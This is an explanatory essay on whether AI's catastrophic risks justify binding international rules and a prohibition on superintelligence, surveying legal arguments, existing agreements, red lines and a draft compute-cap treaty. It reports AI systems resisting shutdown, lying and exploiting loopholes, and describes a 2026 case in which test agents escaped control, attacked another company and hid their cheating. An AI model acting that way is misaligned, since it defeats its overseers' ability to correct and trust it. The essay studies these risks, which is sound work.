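# Do the risks of advanced AI justify binding global principles and a halt to hostile AI?

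## The argument and what its terms mean

The debate is about whether governments should accept binding international rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and stop work on its most dangerous forms. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace the underlying worry to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world, and to the mathematician Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control. Few academics pursued the idea until the 2010s, when rapid progress in deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, made it look less remote.

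Extinction risk is the chance that an event kills every human being. Existential risk also includes a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for instance under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Some terrible events may cause neither extinction nor such a loss. Vold and Harris note that experts put a fairly low probability on human extinction from nuclear war, because the explosions would probably not kill everyone and extinction would have to come later, through uninhabitable land and scarce resources. An argument about "catastrophe" in general therefore covers outcomes of very different severity.

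The best-known short expression of the worry is the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk of May 30, 2023, which reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of computing's Turing Award, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Professors from Chinese universities also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

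The statement's signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority. The statement doesn't specify a ban, treaty, probability or date, or who should act. Its aim, according to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), is to "open up discussion". Both people who build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and people who want that work to stop could sign it, so a signature is evidence of concern but not of support for a halt.

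### The argument in four premises

Anyone who wants binding rules and a halt needs more than the 2023 statement supplies. In its plainest form the argument runs:

1. Advanced AI carries a serious chance of catastrophe, up to human extinction.
2. The harm would cross borders and fall on people who never agreed to the risk.
3. Competition defeats voluntary restraint.
4. Binding common rules and a halt to the dangerous systems would lower the risk at an acceptable cost.

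Therefore states should adopt such rules and such a halt.

"Serious" in premise 1 need not mean "likely". In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a study of what international law requires of states, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) write that most experts who warn of an existential threat hold that nobody can discount it, not that it is highly probable. The dispute over the likelihood of catastrophe and the quality of the evidence concerns this premise.

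Few people contest premise 2 where extinction is concerned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, supports it for lesser harms too, noting that companies often do not bear the losses their systems impose on others and that a system developed in one country may cause harm in another. The Future of Life Institute objects in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that companies proceed without "broad public consent". This makes the question one of rights rather than prudence, since a company's right to risk its own money hardly extends to other people's lives. A critic can answer that benefits cross borders too, and that a patient who loses a future cure because of a halt never agreed to that either. Premise 2 seems to support giving everyone a say in the decision more than it supports any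 particular decision.

One precedent for premise 3 is the open letter of March 2023, in which industry leaders asked for a six-month pause in AI development. Druzin and colleagues observe that no pause followed. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working towards human-level AI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

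Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research institute, model the race between states as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, though both would do better if both held back. Each state in the model decides whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived advantage of arriving first against the perceived risks. So if leaders came to fear the technology more than they feared losing, holding back could be in their interest even without a treaty. Premise 3 is therefore partly a claim about what leaders believe.

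Most of the disputes about this argument concern premise 4. The dispute over how much risk justifies a halt is about what counts as an "acceptable cost". The disputes over whether anyone can define and check a halt, and whether binding agreements hold, are about the claim that the rules "would lower the risk". The dispute over whether rival states can agree involves both premises 3 and 4, and it reveals some tension in the argument, because competition strong enough to defeat every voluntary promise may also keep governments from signing a treaty or complying with one. Premise 4 also combines two proposals, and someone could consistently support binding rules but reject a halt.

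### Superintelligence and self-improvement

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at essentially all intellectual tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition, uses nearly the same definition. The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) is also common in the literature and means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, a level that superintelligence would far exceed.

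Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines and could design one better than itself. That machine could do the same, leading to what Good called an intelligence explosion.

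This self-improvement could stall, though. Vold and Harris report Bengio's speculation that all forms of intelligence may run into a "wall-of-complexity". They also cite the philosopher David Chalmers's list of obstacles, which includes diminishing returns and a shortage of the necessary resources. Rendall and colleagues, however, think the early stages are arguably already visible in the use of AI coding agents in AI engineering. Speed matters for any halt because a fast explosion would leave governments little time between a convincing warning and the explosion itself.

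### Three routes to catastrophe

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this would require a system that is able to undermine control, tends to use that ability, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. The tendency could come from misalignment, which means that the system pursues goals its makers did not intend. In one small experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

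Vold and Harris reconstruct the larger argument from two theses. The first is that a system's intelligence places no logical limit on its goals, so a very capable system could have goals at odds with human values. The second is that almost any goal gives a system reason to pursue certain subgoals, such as improving itself, and some of these are harmful to people. Rendall and colleagues apply the second thesis to being switched off, which would thwart almost any aim a system had. But Vold and Harris conclude only that it is *possible* to build AI that threatens human existence, so the "serious chance" in premise 1 needs further evidence.

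People with bad intentions can misuse an AI system even if it is aligned. For cyberattacks, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI system found 77% of the flaws that organisers had planted in real software. It also describes a November 2025 case in which an attacker used a developer's models to automate 80–90% of an intrusion. For biological weapons, it cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make such weapons. Some experts reply that the difficulty of obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work still stops most novices. The report's evidence ends in December 2025, so these figures understate what current systems can do. The skills involved are also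 dual-use, meaning that they have both peaceful and harmful uses. For example, a program that finds software flaws can help attackers exploit them or engineers repair them.

War is the risk that requires the least technical progress, because fear of a rival's future AI could start one before that AI exists. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that sole possession of superintelligence could let one state overwhelm the rest, and that leaders who foresee this may take preventive action. They point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), cite a war game of an AI race in which the runners-up regularly entered direct military conflict, though players in a game face no real consequences for attacking.

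Rendall and colleagues describe less deliberate paths to war. Military AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might automate its launch decisions. Governments also can't count AI as they count missiles, so two of them may each go to war expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful about a planned preventive attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not destroy the rival's programme, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the variables that affect how tempted a state would be to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, notes that writers on the subject differ dramatically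 over how likely preventive war is.

### What "hostile AI" can mean

Calls to stop "hostile AI" run together three different targets, and people who agree on the phrase may want incompatible policies.

"Hostile AI" can mean AI built to harm people, such as an autonomous weapon that selects and attacks human targets without a human decision. States have already discussed such weapons in arms-control talks. Halting hostile AI in this sense would mean banning AI weapons. Because the ban would apply only to AI designed to harm people, it would not restrict medical or commercial AI, but it also would not cover a general-purpose system that nobody intended as a weapon.

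"Hostile AI" can also mean AI that acts against people after they lose control of it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes a real but limited case from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked another AI company. "Hostile" is a loose word for this danger. Rendall and colleagues stress that a superintelligence could destroy people as a by-product of some other aim. They borrow the physicist Stephen Hawking's example of an engineer who has nothing against ants but whose hydroelectric project floods an anthill. Because the danger lies in what a system can do, whatever its purpose, a halt suited to it would limit general capability. That limit would bind every country, including the one that proposes it. Some existing rules use compute as a rough measure of capability. Compute is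 the computing power used to train or run a system, often counted in total operations.

"Hostile AI" can also mean AI in the hands of an adversary, so one government may consider a model hostile while another considers it friendly. From Washington's point of view, an advanced Chinese military system is an example. Halting hostile AI in this sense means denying the rival technology, chiefly through export controls on advanced chips, while the denying side remains free to continue its own development. Rendall and colleagues show that American policy has wavered even on this, with Washington repeatedly loosening its chip controls, for instance by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Denial also has dangers. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects the idea that great powers should police AI by threatening to attack one another,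 and proposes mutual restraint instead. A person worried about loss of control may well see denial as another move in the AI race.

### Principles, pledges, treaties and halts

A principle is a general standard of conduct, such as fairness or human oversight. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 as a recommendation, which creates no legal obligation. A voluntary pledge is a promise that its maker can withdraw. The safety frameworks that 12 AI companies published or updated in 2025 are largely voluntary pledges, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law.

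A treaty is binding because it creates legal obligations for the states that join it. Druzin and colleagues identify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, adopted in May 2024, as the first legally binding international treaty on the risks of AI. Its drafters deliberately kept its principles general, and it does not specifically address existential risk. A binding treaty is therefore not necessarily strict, since the obligations it creates can be quite vague. A red line is much narrower than a principle because it forbids a specific AI use or behaviour in all circumstances. Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others comply.

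Many advocates of binding rules also appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against a serious threat. It supports acting early, but people who accept it can still disagree about which action to take.

A halt means stopping the development of a defined class of AI systems. It may be a prohibition, which is permanent, or a pause, which lasts until certain conditions are met. In practice the terms overlap, since the Future of Life Institute's "prohibition" comes with conditions for lifting it. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it.

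### Four positions

Advocates of binding ethical principles say international law obliges states to regulate AI's gravest risks, even while the science is unsettled. Advocates of prohibition say nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Advocates of coordinated slowing want the leading developers and their governments to coordinate the pace of development, and would accept a pause only if it covered every serious competitor. Opponents of a global halt say it would sacrifice too many benefits or let whoever cheated take the lead, and that narrower rules and better defences would do more for safety.

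## The case for binding ethical principles in international law

Advocates of binding ethical principles argue that states already have a legal duty to guard against human extinction by AI, although no treaty mentions one. They also want states to accept new, more exact duties by treaty. A government could reject the argument for an existing duty and still sign the treaty, so a flaw in that argument would not defeat the whole position.

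Besides the agreements they sign, states have duties under customary law, which consists of practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them, and under general principles of law. These rules can apply to technologies that nobody had in mind when the rules developed. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security, cites a ruling by the International Court of Justice (ICJ) that the prohibition on the use of force and the laws of war cover all weapons, whatever their technology.

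### From precaution to a legal duty

Druzin and colleagues, writing in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, base the duty on the precautionary principle. They use the wording governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which limits the principle to threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and to cost-effective measures. The declaration concerned the environment, so to extend the principle to AI, they point out that later agreements applied it to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, and that the declaration itself put human beings at the centre of its concerns. If precaution was always meant to protect people, the principle should cover dangers from AI as well as from pollution.

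Scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity at all, a more basic disagreement than one over the odds of a known hazard. Druzin and colleagues think precaution still applies, because a government that waits for proof may get it too late to act. They quote Vanuatu's ambassador, who said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" when making the same argument for small island states in the 1991 climate negotiations.

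The argument must also show that precaution obliges states to act, rather than merely permitting them to. For this, Druzin and colleagues rely heavily on the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, the tribunal's seabed chamber tied precaution to due diligence, the duty to make a serious effort to prevent harm even if the effort may fail. A state that ignored "plausible indications of potential risks" from the contractors it sponsored would breach that duty. In a 2001 dispute over a nuclear fuel plant, the tribunal told Ireland and the United Kingdom that prudence required them to exchange information about the risks and devise ways to deal with them. Druzin and colleagues infer that states must cooperate over AI in the same way.

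The second stage brings in the human right to life, partly because there might be no international tribunal with the power to hear a case based on precaution alone. Human rights bodies already hear complaints, including from climate campaigners. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the regional human rights treaties protect the right to life, and Druzin and colleagues hold that it is also customary law and so binds states that never joined those treaties.

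The negative form of the right to life forbids states from killing people arbitrarily. It covers a government's own AI but not a private company's, because human rights law binds only states. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect human rights, but the principles are not legally binding. Since private companies develop most frontier AI, the argument depends on the positive form of the right, which requires a state to protect people from threats the state did not create. The European Court of Human Rights has held that a natural disaster triggered this duty, so the threat need not come from a person. Druzin and colleagues conclude that a misaligned AI system beyond anyone's control would also trigger it.

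Druzin and colleagues also argue that the danger need not be certain or close. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, has said that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and that a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. Both the Committee and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights have expressly endorsed precaution against environmental dangers. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to protect life to dangerous activities such as running a waste site or a reservoir close to people's homes. They conclude from these rulings that precaution is part of a state's duty to protect life against any large, grave and uncertain threat.

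### What the duty would require

Governments would keep some freedom to choose their methods, but they would at least have to keep assessing the risks of AI and pass laws covering the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of its development, a phrase Druzin and colleagues take from the European Court. If an AI system attacked people without ending humanity, the state would have to investigate and prosecute those responsible for the system and give the victims redress. Developers could not defend themselves by saying that their system was too complex to predict. Druzin and colleagues think that going ahead despite a grave and unpredictable risk should increase a developer's responsibility.

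None of this amounts to a halt. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to others, and a licensing system with real inspections might well satisfy the duty. They come closer when they consider reversing the burden of proof, so that developers would have to show their systems are safe before selling them. Regulators would then have to fully understand the possible harms of an AI product, including extinction, before allowing it on the market. Nobody fully understands today's most capable models, so a regulator who applied that standard literally could approve very little. Druzin and colleagues concede that the reversal does not yet have enough international support. Even if it did, a rule about sales would not cover a model that a company kept for its own use.

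Precaution would still be useful to a cautious government even if it only justified regulation and did not require it. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled that a state setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A state that restricted AI products for safety reasons could cite that ruling if a trading partner challenged the restriction. The claim that precaution justifies regulation seems much more secure than the claim that states must regulate.

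### Where the derivation is weakest

The most obvious problem is the legal status of precaution, and Druzin and colleagues cite a good deal of dissent about it in their footnotes. A WTO panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary international law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that, in general international law, the principle applied only to the environment. In a 2010 dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the ICJ declined to treat it as reversing the burden of proof. These authorities are fairly old, and the law of the sea tribunal insisted on precaution again in 2024. But its opinion concerned greenhouse gases and the sea, so it strengthens the principle in environmental law, where it was already strongest.

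A second difficulty is proving the risk. When someone complains that the police failed to protect a person, the European Court asks whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to that person's life. In 1997 it rejected a complaint by people living near a Swiss power station because they had not shown that its renewed licence put them in specific, grave and imminent danger. Some of the cases that Druzin and colleagues cite in support of their argument are also less helpful than they look. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Human Rights Committee considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years away, but it did not find that Australia had violated the islanders' right to life. In the Turkish waste-site case, a methane explosion had killed 39 people before the Court ruled. No one disputes that landfill gas can explode, but experts still disagree about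 whether anyone will build an AI system able to escape human control permanently.

Human rights treaties mostly require a state to protect people within its own jurisdiction, but most victims of a global catastrophe would live elsewhere. Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 opinion in which the Inter-American Court held that states are responsible for significant damage abroad from activities under their control. The European Court took a narrower view in April 2024, in a climate case that six young people from Portugal had brought against their own country and 32 others. It held that the other countries' emissions did not bring the applicants within those countries' jurisdiction.

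The gap is widest for the two leading AI powers. The United States has long denied that the Covenant applies outside its territory, and China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. Neither has accepted the procedure by which individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, so human rights law loses most of its practical advantage in the two countries where it matters most. Advocates do have a good answer on the question of foreigners when the risk is extinction, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill each government's own citizens too, and a duty to protect them would be reason enough to act. The jurisdictional problem is more serious for lesser harms that one country's AI might inflict on another.

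Litigants can therefore make a respectable argument from the derivation, but a government that rejected it would not be defying settled law. This is one reason many advocates put more effort into written agreements.

### What the existing texts bind states to

Governments have already agreed on several texts about AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists the main ones and notes that many researchers find them insufficient because AI development lacks the oversight that other high-risk sectors face.

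The OECD principles address loss of control, though they are only a recommendation. They call for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The phrase "as appropriate" lets governments and companies decide when such a mechanism is needed, and the principles give no guidance on what to do about a system that resists being switched off.

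UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. UNESCO then had 193 member states, including China but not the United States, which had left and did not rejoin until 2023. The Recommendation says that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should not hand life and death decisions to machines. Like the OECD principles, it has no legal force. It also encourages states to use AI to protect the right to life, such as during disease outbreaks. This complicates the legal-duty argument, because a state that held back medical AI might have to justify doing so under the same right that advocates invoke against dangerous AI.

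The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI binds only the states that ratify it; signing alone does not bind them. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, but it enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

Its central obligation is to keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. One article comes close to a halt by requiring each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with those values. The article requires only the assessment, and each government decides for itself which uses are incompatible.

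The convention's exclusions matter even more for catastrophic risk. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also largely excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A state could therefore comply in full while trying to build superintelligence for its armed forces.

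### Proposals that would go further

On September 22, 2025, Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 politicians, scientists and other public figures signed it, including 10 Nobel laureates. Signatories have ties to companies including Baidu, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis*. In its press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the campaign asks governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026. In the letter, quoted in Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025), the signatories ask that these limits be verifiable and build on existing frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments.

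The signatories suggested several red lines but did not agree on a list. Their suggestions include bans on AI control of nuclear weapons, the design of biological weapons, mass surveillance, AI systems that impersonate people and systems that copy themselves without human permission. Some of these bans restrict how people use AI, while others restrict what an AI system does, even at a user's request. The second kind is much more demanding because a developer would have to guarantee the system's behaviour in advance, and present alignment methods do not provide such a guarantee. Strictly applied, a red line against self-copying could therefore keep a whole class of capable systems off the market, although the signatories did not call for a general halt.

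Days after the announcement, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy chief, objected at the UN Security Council, saying that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The United States has nonetheless accepted one limit of this kind, in an understanding with China that AI should not decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. That understanding is a political commitment rather than a treaty.

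A framework convention would let states start with less agreement. Governments first adopt a general treaty that sets objectives and creates institutions, then later add separate agreements, called protocols, with precise duties. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed one for AI in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024). Their convention would aim to share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks and give humanity a legitimate way to make decisions about its future. States could then add a protocol with binding rules for a particular danger, such as loss of control over AI, without renegotiating the whole treaty.

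The protocols to a framework convention may come late or never. Countries agreed on a framework convention to protect the ozone layer in 1985 and added the Montreal Protocol, with its binding limits, two years later. The climate convention dates from 1992, but its first protocol with binding targets did not take effect until 2005. To reduce this risk, Villalobos and Maas (2024) propose a hybrid in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. Their convention would be broad but would include specific obligations from the start on issues where states already converge.

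Elias Carayannis and John Draper are more concerned with war than with AI development. In *Optimising Peace Through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (2022), they distinguish a state that uses superintelligence to dominate the world from a superintelligence that wages war on its own behalf. They propose a treaty committing all states to peace as a remedy for both. They argue, in part, that a superintelligence that arose in a peaceful world would have more reason to conform to peaceful norms than one that arose where war was normal. Their argument about states is easier to accept, since governments that do not expect war have less need for militarised AI. But the UN Charter already forbids aggressive war, so Carayannis and Draper need to explain why a new treaty would work better. Their argument about superintelligence depends on how it would form its goals, which nobody knows.

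In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that technology leaders' own warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. These warnings could also support the legal-duty argument, because a government that has heard them from the people building the systems can hardly call the danger unforeseeable.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If so, binding rules would not depend on either government's altruism, though the argument would hold only if both countries showed restraint. The companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), favours constraints that outsiders can verify and audit. Martin and Kelly had already written in Just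 Security in August about Canada's new AI strategy, which they regard as a rule-of-law model for governing AI risks.

Binding rules also raise the question of who should write them. In a July 2026 commentary carried by Singapore Law Watch, Chesterman and Hall call for an international AI agency. They admit that the UN's new dialogue on AI governance moves slowly, but they value it because it includes every country, even those that build no powerful models but will be affected by them. They think AI companies should be heard but should not set the terms. This reasoning applies the consent argument to institutions, and it favours a broad treaty over a bargain between two or three powers.

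### The religious case

The Catholic Church reaches a similar conclusion from human dignity. Pope Francis called for a binding international treaty on AI in his message for the World Day of Peace on January 1, 2024. His successor, Leo XIV, devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. An encyclical is a formal letter of papal teaching that carries moral authority for Catholics but creates no duties for states.

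According to Catholic World News, Pope Leo told AI scientists on October 30, 2026 that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that institutions, especially international ones, are now needed to put them into practice. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, and warned that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. That warning fits the legal-duty argument, which depends on holding a person or a state responsible when a system does harm. Readers who do not share the Pope's theology can still accept his view that such institutions are needed.

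### Do principles change conduct?

In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt made the best-known objection to relying on principles. Many of the ethical codes that companies and governments had published by then resembled the principles of medical ethics. He argued that such principles work as well as they do in medicine because doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and a long professional history that has taught them what good conduct looks like. Doctors also have tested ways of turning principles into daily practice, and they can lose their licences or be sued if they fail. AI developers had little of this, and they worked mainly for companies whose interests might conflict with those of the people their systems affected. He also warned that agreement on words such as "fairness" and "dignity" can hide deep disagreement about what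 they require.

Binding law would address part of this objection, since a licensing regime of the kind Druzin and colleagues describe would hold AI developers accountable much as doctors are. But it would not settle what vague words mean. The Council of Europe's convention shows that states can bind themselves to a principle and still decide almost entirely for themselves what it requires. Mittelstadt's criticism therefore applies fully to a treaty made only of general principles.

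Advocates of red lines reply that a narrow prohibition avoids the difficulty. Two governments can agree that no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon without first agreeing on a theory of human dignity. An official ordered to connect such a system knows that doing so is forbidden. Narrow rules also give a court or an inspector something definite to look for.

The reply is convincing for uses that people can describe in advance, but less so for what AI might do by itself. A ban on "uncontrollable" systems, for instance, would bring back the arguments about meaning, since developers and regulators would have to agree on how much human control is enough. A list of specific forbidden acts would be clearer, but a general-purpose system could cause a catastrophe in a way that nobody had thought to list.

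## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

A treaty that lists forbidden acts may leave out the one that causes the catastrophe. Advocates of prohibition would avoid this by forbidding anyone to build a superintelligence for any purpose. The best-known version of their case is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their claim is narrower than the title, because they expect human extinction if someone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI. They leave open that people might one day learn to build it safely.

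### Why it would not matter who built it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from the same institute, briefly explains the technical worry. A modern AI system's behaviour comes from an automated training process, not from code that engineers write line by line. The process adjusts up to trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Nobody can give the system a particular goal by editing those numbers, or predict with any certainty how it will act in situations unlike its training.

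Current AI systems misbehave in ways their developers try to prevent. Users can trick them into producing forbidden output, and the systems sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks. Scher and colleagues infer that developers who can't solve these easier problems are unlikely to solve the harder ones in time. A more recent example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents looked for answers to their assignment and tried to hide the cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). This is good evidence that training doesn't reliably make agents obey, though cheating on an assignment is far from killing everyone.

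Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures. Prohibitionists think this method would fail for superintelligence, because the hardest alignment problems may appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Developers would then have to succeed on the first attempt, with a kind of system nobody had been able to test. Much of the case for prohibition depends on this argument. Someone who expects the serious problems to appear early, in weaker systems that people can still correct, could accept everything else prohibitionists say about alignment research and still see no need for a ban.

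Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Aligned to whom?*, part of the book's online supplement, that the question of whose values a superintelligence should have is moot for now because nobody can put any chosen values into an AI. They think the first builder would die along with everyone else, so a government could not gain control of the world by winning a race to build one. They call artificial superintelligence (ASI) "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp". They advise leaders to decide first whether to rush ahead, and only later what humanity should do with a superintelligence it knew how to control.

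Yudkowsky and Soares have a tentative answer to the later question, which they call coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would look for what people would agree on if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be. It would count the wishes of all living humans, mainly because that is the easiest rule for people who disagree to accept. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't want a ban to depend on this idea, since governments that disagree about religion or politics can still agree that they want to survive.

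The claim that it doesn't matter who builds superintelligence depends on the claim that nobody could control it. If a developer could control it even fairly well, it would matter enormously who that developer was, and a government that believed such control was possible would still be tempted to race.

### The 2025 statement

Many supporters of a prohibition are much less certain of disaster than Yudkowsky and Soares. They could still sign the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed, including Hinton, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

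The requirement for scientific consensus puts the burden of proof on developers. The requirement for public support would let people refuse superintelligence even if scientists considered it safe, perhaps because they did not want machines to replace them at work. The statement leaves open who would judge the consensus and how much public support counts as strong. That is reasonable in a short public appeal, but a treaty would have to settle both questions.

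Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI has argued that companies cannot be the judges of their own models' safety. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest risk rating in its own safety framework. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) cites a Financial Times report, published soon afterwards, that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for such assessments. Other staff may have taken over the work, but the report illustrates how freely a company can rearrange safeguards it imposed on itself.

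In a September article for TIME, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Scher and colleagues also argue against waiting, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear and because, once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who might train another.

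### A treaty in fifteen articles

Miotti had already drafted a treaty in 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. It would have banned the development, possession and use of any AI system that took more than 10²⁴ operations to develop, and regulated those that took more than 10²¹. States would have met in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits. They would have reported suspected violators to the UN Security Council. The draft left the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations.

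Scher and colleagues start from the same cap of 10²⁴ operations and add ways to enforce it, though they describe their numbers as guesses. In Article I, each state promises not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it, Article IV limits compute instead.

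| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Prohibited |

For a run that needs approval, the developer must open its training code and data to officials. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. The cap is strict enough that between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but developers could not improve them much. The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above the cap.

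Articles V to VII would require anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) to keep them in a declared facility. States would have 120 days to register all such clusters and would update the register every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing models, subject to inspections, camera monitoring and power measurements to detect forbidden training. Operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify. Officials would also track every new AI chip from the factory onwards.

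The figure of 16 comes from a calculation of how much harm a hidden cluster could do. Under fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone cheating with a small cluster could therefore do some unmonitored training but would find a prohibited run impractical. Clusters that small would still have to be found, and the proposal's own timetable doesn't have them registered until the second year, well after the treaty's 120-day deadline.

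A limit on compute would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after four years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what originally took 81 times as many. Article VIII therefore restricts research on more efficient general-purpose training, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. States would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would still be allowed if it didn't advance general capabilities.

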